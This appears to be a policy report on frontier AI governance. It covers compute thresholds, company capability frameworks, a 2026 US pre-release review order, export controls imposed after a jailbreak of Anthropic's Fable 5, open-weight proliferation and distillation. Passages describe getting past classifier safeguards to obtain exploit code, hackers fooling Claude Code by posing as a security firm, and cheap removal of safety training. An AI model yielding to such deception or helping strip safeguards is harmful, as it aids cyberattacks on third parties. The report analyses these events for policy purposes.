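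OpenAI's o1, from 2024, is Epoch AI's main example of how much a later stage of training can add. It scored 77 per cent on a test of hard science questions, up from GPT-4o's 48, and 95 per cent on the hardest level of a mathematics test, up from 50. Epoch AI thinks the extra training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. It isn't certain that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, and o1 also spends longer on each answer, so reinforcement learning can't account for the whole gain. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a clearer case. Reinforcement learning raised its score on a mathematics competition from 10 to 71 per cent, using a fifth as much compute as its pretraining.

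Laws can deal with part of this problem by counting the compute used in every stage of training. President Biden's executive order left it unclear whether later training counted. Pistillo and Villalobos pointed out that a developer could avoid the reporting duty by training a model to just below the threshold and then adding more general training. The EU and all three states now include later training in the total. Heim and Koessler had advised against this in 2024, because later training usually took about 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining and at most about 14 per cent. That advice is now outdated. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, notes reports that xAI used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pretraining.

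A simple total still counts every operation as equally useful. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pretraining and a tenth as much for reinforcement learning. The total of 8.8 × 10²⁵ is below the American threshold, but the model may reason better than one with twice as much pretraining and no reinforcement learning. This problem could shrink as reinforcement learning grows. Ord observes that the roughly 10²⁶ FLOP xAI used on it for Grok 4 doesn't seem to have improved the model much. If the early gains were the ones that took the least compute, the total will again become a better guide to capability.

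Developers also use compute that the total may not include. They train separate "reward models" to score a model's attempts, and they use existing models to write training material for new ones. Writing such material took about a quarter of the pretraining compute for Microsoft's phi-4. The EU counts this work, but the state laws don't mention it. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that enlarging a small trained model takes 20 to 76 per cent less compute than training the larger one from scratch, and that reusing a model, for instance by distillation, reduces compute by up to tenfold. New York's original act covered models distilled from frontier models at a cost above $5 million, according to JD Supra, but the definition in the amended act no longer mentions them.

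Changes that other people make to a model are even harder to cover. In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes responsible for it only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, that would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. California defines a "frontier developer" as someone who has used or intends to use more than 10²⁶ operations, so a person who downloads a frontier model and trains it a little more does not seem to qualify. Removing a model's safety training takes a tiny fraction of either amount. This gap may matter more for proliferation than any dispute about how to count a developer's own training.

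### Letting a model think for longer

A developer or user can also get better answers from a finished model by using more compute per answer. The model may write out a long chain of reasoning, or try a problem many times and keep the best attempt. None of the four laws counts compute that users spend this way after release.

Pistillo and Villalobos describe an exchange rate between training and inference compute. If a user runs a model with 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute, the developer can usually get the same performance with about a hundredth of the training compute. In mathematics and coding, 100,000 to a million times as much inference compute replaces a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 in training compute. Ord gives a similar rate for smaller changes. Ten times the inference compute is worth three to ten times the pretraining compute, though gains often level off after a few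 further factors of ten. Ord's figure comes from earlier work by Villalobos, so the two estimates aren't independent.

At these rates, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below every threshold in the table, could match one trained with 10²⁶. Whether this is practical depends on how many answers someone needs. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight, so a model with 100 billion weights uses about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP for an answer of 1,000 tokens. A thousand times that is 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which would take one H100 about half an hour at a tenth of its rated speed. Someone who wants ten good answers could easily afford that, but it would be far too expensive for a company with millions of customers.

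Ord similarly concludes that stolen or open model weights are worth less to a business if good performance requires a lot of inference, because the business still has to pay for the chips. But someone who needs help with only a few tasks, such as making a weapon, can get that help from more models.

Extra inference best makes up for less training where the model or a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Attackers searching for software flaws can check their results by running each attempted exploit. Advice on growing a pathogen is harder to check, since it has to be tested in a laboratory. Training thresholds are therefore probably a poorer guide to cyber risks than to biological ones.

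Tools have a similar effect. Epoch AI points out that a model can do more when it has web search or a place to run code, even without extra training.

### How better algorithms erode a fixed line

If the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of r each year, the time it takes to fall tenfold is

t = ln(10) / ln(r).

With r = 3, a common working assumption, t = 2.30 / 1.10, or about 2.1 years. An ability that took 10²⁶ FLOP at the start then takes only 10²⁵, and a developer can reach it without coming near the American threshold. Nobody knows the current rate precisely, and it differs between skills, so it is worth seeing how much the answer depends on it:

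| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP to become 10²⁵ |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years |
| 5-fold | 1.4 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year |

The EU agreed on its threshold in December 2023. Kumar and Manning list Google's Gemini Ultra, at about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as the largest model of that year. If the compute needed for the same ability fell to a third each year, after three years it would be 5 × 10²⁵ / 27, or about 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a fifth of the EU's threshold. Even if it only halved each year, it would be about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, still below the threshold. DeepSeek's V3 suggests that this is realistic, since it is a competitive model and its main training run took about a third of the threshold.

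Whether a training-compute threshold should fall or rise over time depends on which dangers it is meant to catch. Some dangers begin at a fixed level of ability. A model that can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon is just as dangerous when it costs a tenth as much to train, and more people can then train one. A regulator worried about such dangers should lower the threshold over time. Other dangers come from abilities that nobody has seen before, which will usually appear first in the largest models. For those, a regulator can raise the threshold as older models prove harmless.

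Heim and Koessler accept both arguments and conclude that the right direction isn't obvious. They also consider how well society has adapted, since last year's models are less of a threat once most companies have repaired the software flaws those models could find.

### The dispute over a first filter

The computer scientist Sara Hooker is the best-known critic of compute thresholds. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), her paper on the subject, argues that training compute is a poor proxy for risk and that thresholds based on it may quickly become obsolete. Pistillo and Villalobos quote her as saying that many techniques greatly improve performance but are "completely ignored by compute thresholds" because they add nothing to training FLOP. They also quote the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who warns that a threshold encourages companies to stay below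 it without making their models safer.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's paper misjudges what thresholds are for. They agree that compute is a crude proxy for ability and an even cruder one for danger, so regulators should not use it to decide which safeguards a model needs. They want regulators to use it as a first filter, to choose which models to examine more closely. Regulators can then test those models to decide what the developers have to do.

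The case for using training compute as the trigger is largely practical. A company can estimate a model's training compute before training begins, when it can't yet test the model or count its users. A cloud provider could check the figure without seeing the company's code or data. Using more compute also costs more, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms. A developer that uses less compute to avoid the law usually gets a weaker model, which discourages evasion.

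The current laws mostly follow this approach. None of them bans a model's release just because it is above the threshold. They only require its developer to examine it or report on it. This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, since the burden is some paperwork for a company that can afford a very large training run.

Using a threshold to trigger closer testing is a weaker answer to Hooker's complaint about the models that thresholds miss, because a dangerous model below the line doesn't trigger the tests. Heim and Koessler's argument about evasion has also weakened since 2024, because reinforcement learning and longer inference let developers recover the ability they lose by training with less compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pretraining can have the same effect as using 5 to 20 times as much training compute.

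Training compute is still a reasonable way to identify the few companies at the frontier. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI train models so large that no sensible accounting rule would leave them all out. A compute threshold is most likely to miss developers who follow the frontier using less compute, makers of specialised models, and people who modify published weights, the groups that matter most for proliferation.

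### Proposed repairs

One proposal is to set the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning tested a rule that covers every new model within a factor of ten of that run. Their median forecast is that it would cover 14 to 16 models a year through 2028, which is steady enough for a regulator to plan its staffing. With Grok 4 as the largest run, the threshold would be 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a new model trained with as much compute as Llama 3.1 would be exempt.

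A threshold that moves with the frontier also has drawbacks. Companies often keep their training compute secret, so a rival's unpublished run could put a developer outside the rules, or suddenly inside them. California has asked its Department of Technology to recommend updates to its definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must favour definitions that outsiders can verify and that let developers know in advance whether they are covered, and a moving threshold does badly on both counts. It also rises while better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reproduce known dangers, so it suits the search for new abilities but not the control of known ones.

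California's legislature considered a different kind of moving threshold for SB 1047, the stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. An early draft covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024, judged by common benchmarks. The threshold would have stayed at the same level of ability even as the compute needed to reach it fell. The legislature replaced it with a fixed number of operations and a cost above $100 million. According to the Carnegie Endowment, critics then objected that the bill could not adopt other measures as the technology changed.

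Heim and Koessler call the idea behind the early draft "effective compute". They consider it a better proxy for risk than plain compute but much harder to measure. Using it would also bring many more models under the law each year, most of them from companies with fewer resources to comply.

A trigger based on money is simpler to apply. Training a model with 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours at 40 per cent of rated speed, which would cost about $140 million at $2 an hour. As chips become cheaper, $100 million buys more operations, so a limit set at that amount allows more compute without any new law. That keeps costs down for small firms, but it exempts increasingly capable models every year.

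New York first defined a large developer by its compute and then switched to California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Revenue is easy to audit, but it measures sales, not the scale of research. A threshold based on spending on AI development would cover well-funded start-ups with no customers. It would also count experiments, reward models and synthetic data, which a measure of the final training run mostly leaves out. Epoch AI recommends that policymakers consider rules for whole organisations, partly because such rules avoid arguments about which operations count. These rules would suit a law about racing, since companies decide whether to hurry or skip a test, but they would do nothing about a small group that modifies a published model.

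Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to take account of inference as well. If a model is sold with a very long thinking time, a law could treat it as if it had been trained with more compute. Under their conversion rate, a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and run at 1,000 times the usual inference would count as 3 × 10²⁶ and come under the American laws. But there is no legal definition of "usual", and methods for using inference efficiently keep improving. The developer of an open-weight model also can't know how much inference its users will run.

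Regulators could avoid that calculation by requiring developers to test each model with the longest thinking time and best tools that a determined user could afford. These tests would measure what the model can do directly, and a law could impose duties on the developer of any model that exceeded a capability threshold. Developers would still need a simple first filter to identify which models to test.

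## Reviewing models before release and blocking them

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or government applies safeguards or restrictions. Testers check whether a model has reached that level, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. The leading developers wrote such thresholds into their policies well before the US government adopted one.

### How company thresholds work

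Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar written frameworks. Each company names a danger, such as help with making a biological weapon, and describes the level of ability it considers too risky without extra protection. Its staff and outside experts then test new models on tasks that resemble parts of the dangerous work. If a model reaches that level, or if the testers can't rule it out, the company is supposed to add safeguards.

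| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework and version | Responsible Scaling Policy, February 2026 | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 |
| Dangers include | Chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research |
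| Trigger | A capability threshold for each danger | "High" or "Critical" capability | A "critical capability level", with warning tests set below it |
| Safeguards | Filters against misuse, better protection of the weights | At High, before release; at Critical, during development too | Better protection of the weights, a written case that release is safe |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |

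In all three cases the company chooses the threshold, runs or commissions the tests and judges the results. OpenAI's framework also lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic once promised to hold back any model it could not make safe enough. Since February 2026 it has promised a delay only if it is ahead of its rivals and sees a significant risk of catastrophe. These thresholds are therefore weakest in a close race, when a company has the most reason to hurry.

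Tests can prove that a model has a dangerous ability, but they can't reliably rule one out, because a model that fails a task may only have needed better tools, more time or a cleverer prompt. Safeguards can also fail, because users find prompts that get around them, known as "jailbreaks".

In June 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names, and the release depended heavily on its safeguards. Mythos 5, which had few safeguards, went to a small number of trusted organisations that use it to defend software through Project Glasswing. Fable 5 went to everyone else. Smaller AI systems called classifiers monitored each conversation with Fable 5 and blocked apparent requests for help with cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a user who got slightly past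 them would still not reach anything dangerous. But a user who got completely past them would have had one of the best hacking tools in the world.

### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an earlier Mythos model was unusually good at hacking, which pushed the White House towards reviewing models. President Trump was due to sign an order in May, but the White House dropped the signing over fears that the order would endanger the American lead in AI. The proposed review period fell from 90 days to 30. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June.

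The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) tells agencies to develop classified benchmarks for the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can ask the government whether a model they are still building qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. They can also work with officials to choose those partners. The 30 days end when the partners get the model, so the public may wait longer.

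This staged release is meant to let defenders find and fix flaws in their software before attackers can use the same model. The order also sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding flaws and distributing fixes. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Treasury, which leads the clearinghouse, had not specifically requested fiscal 2027 funding for it. The report also warns that a government store of model details and unfixed flaws would attract attackers.

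All of this is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out using its review provisions to create a licensing or preclearance requirement. Within a week, Heath (2026) still criticised the order in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* for relying on broad executive discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking.

The order left the details to a framework that agencies had to write within 60 days. An official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final but would not describe it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House discussed it with large technology companies the next day but has not published it. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued for the text in September. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director withheld all 30 records it had found.

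The government had to list the records it was withholding, and the list gives some idea of how the review system works. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises it. The framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July. Another 28 records, nearly all emails to AI companies, identify the trusted partners that the government had cleared for early access to a model. These records date from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were approving partners more than a month before they had a final framework.

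There is a good case for keeping the benchmarks secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them, and an attacker would learn which abilities worry the NSA most. The case for secrecy is much weaker for the rules on which models qualify and what their developers should do. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the big companies have read those rules, while the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Conner (2026) adds in *The Many Open Questions* that no outsider knows whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a ban could matter for safety, since the UK's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release.

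### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic showed the government its new model in advance, as the order envisaged, and released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around Fable's safeguards. When senior officials heard about this, they spent hours on tense calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* cites a *Politico* report that the officials included Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

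On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get an export licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The requirement took effect immediately and covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, but not lawful permanent residents. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

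The order covered only foreigners, but Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign. People open accounts with an email address, and R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that the registration form doesn't ask for nationality. A user abroad can appear to be in the United States by using a virtual private network. Blocking foreign internet addresses would also not have stopped a French engineer in San Francisco from using the models. Anthropic therefore switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

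The government relaxed the ban in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter that let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. The letter did not relax the ban on Fable 5, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Meanwhile Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but refuses harmless programming requests more often. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, faster warnings about jailbreaks, staff to work alongside its testers, and computing power for its research.

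The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious the jailbreak was, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both accounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, gave the government's side. He said a trusted partner had shown that the jailbreak could help someone get a cyber weapon working. He also said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused, putting its product ahead of safety. An official told *Politico* that the controls were "a last resort".

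Anthropic says the jailbreak was narrow. In its account, Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. When Anthropic gave other models the same tasks, several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. It also says the Commerce Department's own testing centre, CAISI, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

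Anthropic's account has more technical detail, and the government has published nothing that contradicts it. But Anthropic chose which tests to report and is the only source for CAISI's verdict. If the account is right, the ban barely limited attackers, because they could have done the same work with models that stayed online. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* notes that Chinese developers released capable open-weight models that same week.

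The officials' fear is easier to understand if they were thinking about the next jailbreak. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, so a broader jailbreak of Fable could have given the public something close to Mythos. Anthropic had said that someone would probably find such a jailbreak eventually. That risk would justify urgent testing, and perhaps a pause, but a rule based on users' nationality was a poor fit for it, because an American criminal can misuse a model as easily as a foreign criminal can.

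CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic relations, argues that the shutdown hurt the people who use the models to defend software, angered Europeans and helped Chinese competitors. Critics suspected that the government held a grudge against Anthropic. The Pentagon had designated the company a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year, in a dispute that was still in court, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the new controls. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities.

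The trouble arose partly because nobody had agreed how bad a jailbreak must be before a government should act. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google that would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score very low on how much it adds to existing tools.

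On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told users that this was "bad news" and that the company had planned an open launch. The government approved a broad release on 8 July, according to an Axios report cited in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The Center, a left-leaning think tank, concludes that the framework is voluntary in name only, as does the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026).

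They are probably right about the largest American companies. OpenAI agreed to the limits without a formal order, but it did so two weeks after the government shut down a competitor's best product. Licensing in this form can delay a release by days or weeks. It has no published standard that a company could plan for, and officials can apply it to one company and spare another.

### Is using a model abroad an export?

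The Commerce Department has long used "is informed" letters, like the one it sent to Anthropic, to tell a single company privately and with immediate effect that it needs a licence for particular exports. It has often used them to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The June letter was new because the department treated an AI model as the controlled item and the use of that model over the internet as an export.

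US export law covers some transfers inside the country. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States, the law treats this as an export to the foreigner's home country, called a "deemed export". An engineer who handles a model's weights probably receives technology in this sense. An ordinary user gets answers from the model but never sees its weights or code.

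Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that treating that exchange as a release of the model is a considerable stretch. In 2016 BIS explained that potential access to a technology is not enough on its own to count as a release. Its older opinions on remote computing support the same reading. The House's bill on remote access does too, since members would hardly have needed it if existing law already covered such access.

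The government could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by distillation, so access gives away the technology after all. The essay compares this to reverse-engineering object code, the translated version of source code that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule doesn't cover object code, even though a skilled person can slowly and imperfectly reconstruct something like the source code from it. If that possibility isn't enough to bring object code under the rule, distillation is a weak reason to bring model access under it.

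Rozenshtein describes a better argument for the government. Export rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some hacking tools are controlled items. So a model's answer explaining how to build such a tool might be controlled technology, and the user does receive that answer. But the letter restricted two whole models and didn't identify any dangerous answers or the items they would help to make. The argument could support a duty to block certain answers, but it would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters didn't work, which was in dispute.

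The two legal powers Commerce cited were also poorly suited to this use. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other concerns exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some reason to worry about those services, but knows of no precedent for using the second power against every foreigner.

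Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the company regained access without winning its case. If access to a model counts as an export, officials could demand a licence for almost any AI service with foreign users, and for much of the work that foreign engineers do at American companies.

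Model weights fit export law much better than access does. The AI Diffusion Rule gave the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations their own classification, 4E091. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but the Trump administration abandoned the rule two days earlier, so no company had to apply for a licence under it.

The classification was still in the regulations in June 2026, but the government had promised not to enforce it. Enforcing it wouldn't have stopped foreigners from using Fable 5, because people can use the model from abroad while the weights stay on the provider's servers. A control on weights is more useful when a company wants to install its model in a foreign data centre or hand over a copy. It also restricts foreign employees. Rozenshtein warns that this could shut out some of the researchers needed to repair a dangerous model, and would make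 it harder for American companies to hire from abroad.

### Proposals in Congress

None of the main bills on frontier models has become law. The mildest is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft that would set rules for transparency, assessment and security testing, according to the Congressional Research Service. Officials would learn about a dangerous model from testing, but they would need another legal power to keep it off the market. A Senate draft would let the government block models. The Center for American Progress regards the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts at a system for governing frontier models.

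Anthropic supports a blocking power in principle. In an essay published days before the June letter, Amodei proposed letting the government stop a model that outside assessors find unacceptably dangerous. *Echoes of Export Control Past* (Forecast International, 2026) quotes his conditions, which limit the power to cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up those dangers, and require protection against political favouritism. Of these four risks, Executive Order 14409 covers only cyberattacks. The Center for American Progress wants any restriction to be temporary, public and subject to court challenge, and perhaps to a congressional override. The June letter met almost none of these conditions.

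Under a statute, companies would know the standard in advance, and the government would no longer have to argue that answering a question is an export. A statute would also last longer than an executive order, which a president can revoke in a day, as Trump did with Biden's.

A power to block releases could still face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Courts are especially suspicious of "prior restraints", rules that require official permission before someone can publish. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think the amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, yet they classify limits on open release, or on access through a developer's servers, as prior restraints. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) finds it unclear whether weights are speech and recommends building speech protections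 into any licensing system in case courts decide that they are.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes much further. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI that already exists. Casar has since said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress. These bans would apply while a model is still in the laboratory, unlike a power to block releases.

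### Models that escape review

The largest known gap in the present system is open-weight models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the exemption in August. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) likewise describes the framework as covering models whose developers keep their code private. For limiting proliferation, review before release matters most for the models this system exempts, because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded, whereas Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 for every user within hours. Foreign developers can also publish models without US approval.

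American developers of closed models can also decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service notes this gap and adds that officials might define covered models too narrowly or have too little time to find the dangers. After the June letter, Anthropic and OpenAI have strong reasons to cooperate, but a smaller company that has never seen the framework may not realise that its model qualifies.

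The classified benchmarks test only cyber abilities, so a model that gave expert help with a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify as a covered frontier model. CAISI has earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and the companies' own frameworks include biological weapons, but neither the agreements nor the frameworks give the government clear power to stop a release.

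Models that a company uses only for its own work are harder still to cover. Under the order, a developer can ask whether an unfinished model qualifies, but the review period counts back from a planned release to trusted partners, so it never begins if the company never plans one. Such a model could still be stolen or help build its successors, which matters for racing. The state laws cover some of this by requiring large developers to send officials summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use.

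The federal government has taken two limited steps on internal use. A presidential memorandum of 5 June tells defence, energy and intelligence officials to help companies secure their data centres and advanced AI, which could make model weights harder to steal. In its letter to Anthropic, the government cut off the company's foreign employees from the models but left its American staff free to use them for anything. To cover internal models properly, a rule would have to tie the test to a stage of training or to first use inside the company, and give inspectors access before any customer is involved.

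## How capabilities spread without chips

A developer short of chips can still get a strong model. It can download weights that another company has published, train a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers, or steal the weights. It can also wait, because the cost of any given capability falls every year. Criminals and small groups depend entirely on these routes because they can't train a frontier model themselves.

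### Why nobody can take back published weights

A company that runs a model on its own servers can see what customers do with it. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers it believed were backed by the Chinese state had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 companies and government bodies. They had fooled the model by posing as a security firm. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude Code did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. A provider that notices such an attack can close accounts, add filters or switch the model off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

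A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up all of these powers. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and downloads in a little over two hours at a gigabit per second. Once other people have copies, the developer can correct a fault only by issuing a new version, which nobody has to install. Pilz, Heim and Brown call this "irreversible proliferation" in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023).

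Users can also strip out a model's safety training. According to a November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, doing this to a leading Chinese model costs a few thousand dollars of compute. Users still need chips to run the model, but a small group needs to run only one copy, and a consumer graphics card is enough for weaker models. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that fit on one such card trailed the frontier by a year or less.

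### How far behind the best open models are

Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models, so open models trail closed ones by about as much as China trails the United States. Analysts measure both gaps the same way. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared two open models with the closed frontier on 3 December. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) looked only at cyber capabilities, where the best open model was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu.

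| Source | Open-weight model | Ability compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | General | 93 days |
| Raschka | Ergo (Amazon) | General | 177 days |
| House Homeland Security Committee | Zhipu's newest model in September 2026 | Building complete cyber exploits | About 5 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | Cyber | 6–7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |

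The House committees compare Zhipu's model with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release in April. They conclude that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. The test came from an American frontier developer, unnamed in the report's foreword, and such companies compete with open models for customers. Still, a five-month lag on one skill is close to Barry's six to seven months on a broader index, and either lag leaves defenders with less than a year.

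How far capabilities appear to have spread depends partly on the tests used. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against measuring every generation of models with one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark reflects what was hard when it was written. They judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its business. They don't think this was true of DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025.

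The lead among open models also changes quickly. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was the most cyber-capable in June 2026, CAISI (2026) then found that Kimi K3 outperformed it, and by September a newer Zhipu model was ahead. Leading developers need not be giant companies. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, had revenue of $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI (2026), about a fifth of the revenue at which the American state laws impose their full duties.

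### Chinese models inside American companies

Nobody knows how many American businesses use Chinese open-weight models, because a company that downloads one doesn't have to pay or tell anyone. The House committees investigated Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor.

Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and one also summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid any Chinese developer, so spending figures would miss nearly all of this use.

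The committees liken the trend to the spread of Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove. The comparison is imperfect, because replacing a model is much easier than replacing equipment on cell towers across rural America. DoorDash thought that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months. Running the models on American servers also greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China, as the committees accept. Their concern about hidden origins is more convincing, since a company can rename and adapt a model, then build it into a product whose buyers never learn where it came from.

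Three willing adopters can't show how common the practice is, but their reasons show why a ban would hurt companies. They chose these models for their price and flexibility, and the committees found no American open model that matched them on both. The committees propose, among other things, a national effort to build one, which would reduce dependence on China. But a strong American open model would spread dangerous capabilities just as freely as a Chinese one.

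### Learning from a stronger model's answers

In distillation, a developer sends questions to a strong "teacher" model, keeps the good answers and trains its own "student" model to produce similar ones. The developer never sees the teacher's weights. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a second OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples to train a Qwen model. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) describes this project among more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method appeals to developers short of computing power because they can reuse the answer to one expensive question many times.

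Distillation can pass on selected skills, such as planning a program or working through a proof. It can't reproduce everything the teacher model can do, because the teacher's answers cover only the questions it was asked. The student model also needs broad general training first. American agencies say "billions of tokens" have been taken from American models, but even 10 billion would be less than 0.1 per cent of the 15.6 trillion on which Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model. Distilled answers are far more useful per token than ordinary web text, so they can matter a lot in the later stages of training. A developer still needs chips for the rest of the training.

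The figure comes from a September 2026 joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and say they acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". They report that the companies reached American models through a grey market of proxies, shared premium subscriptions across teams of developers, and tried to extract the models' chains of reasoning as well as their answers. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy.

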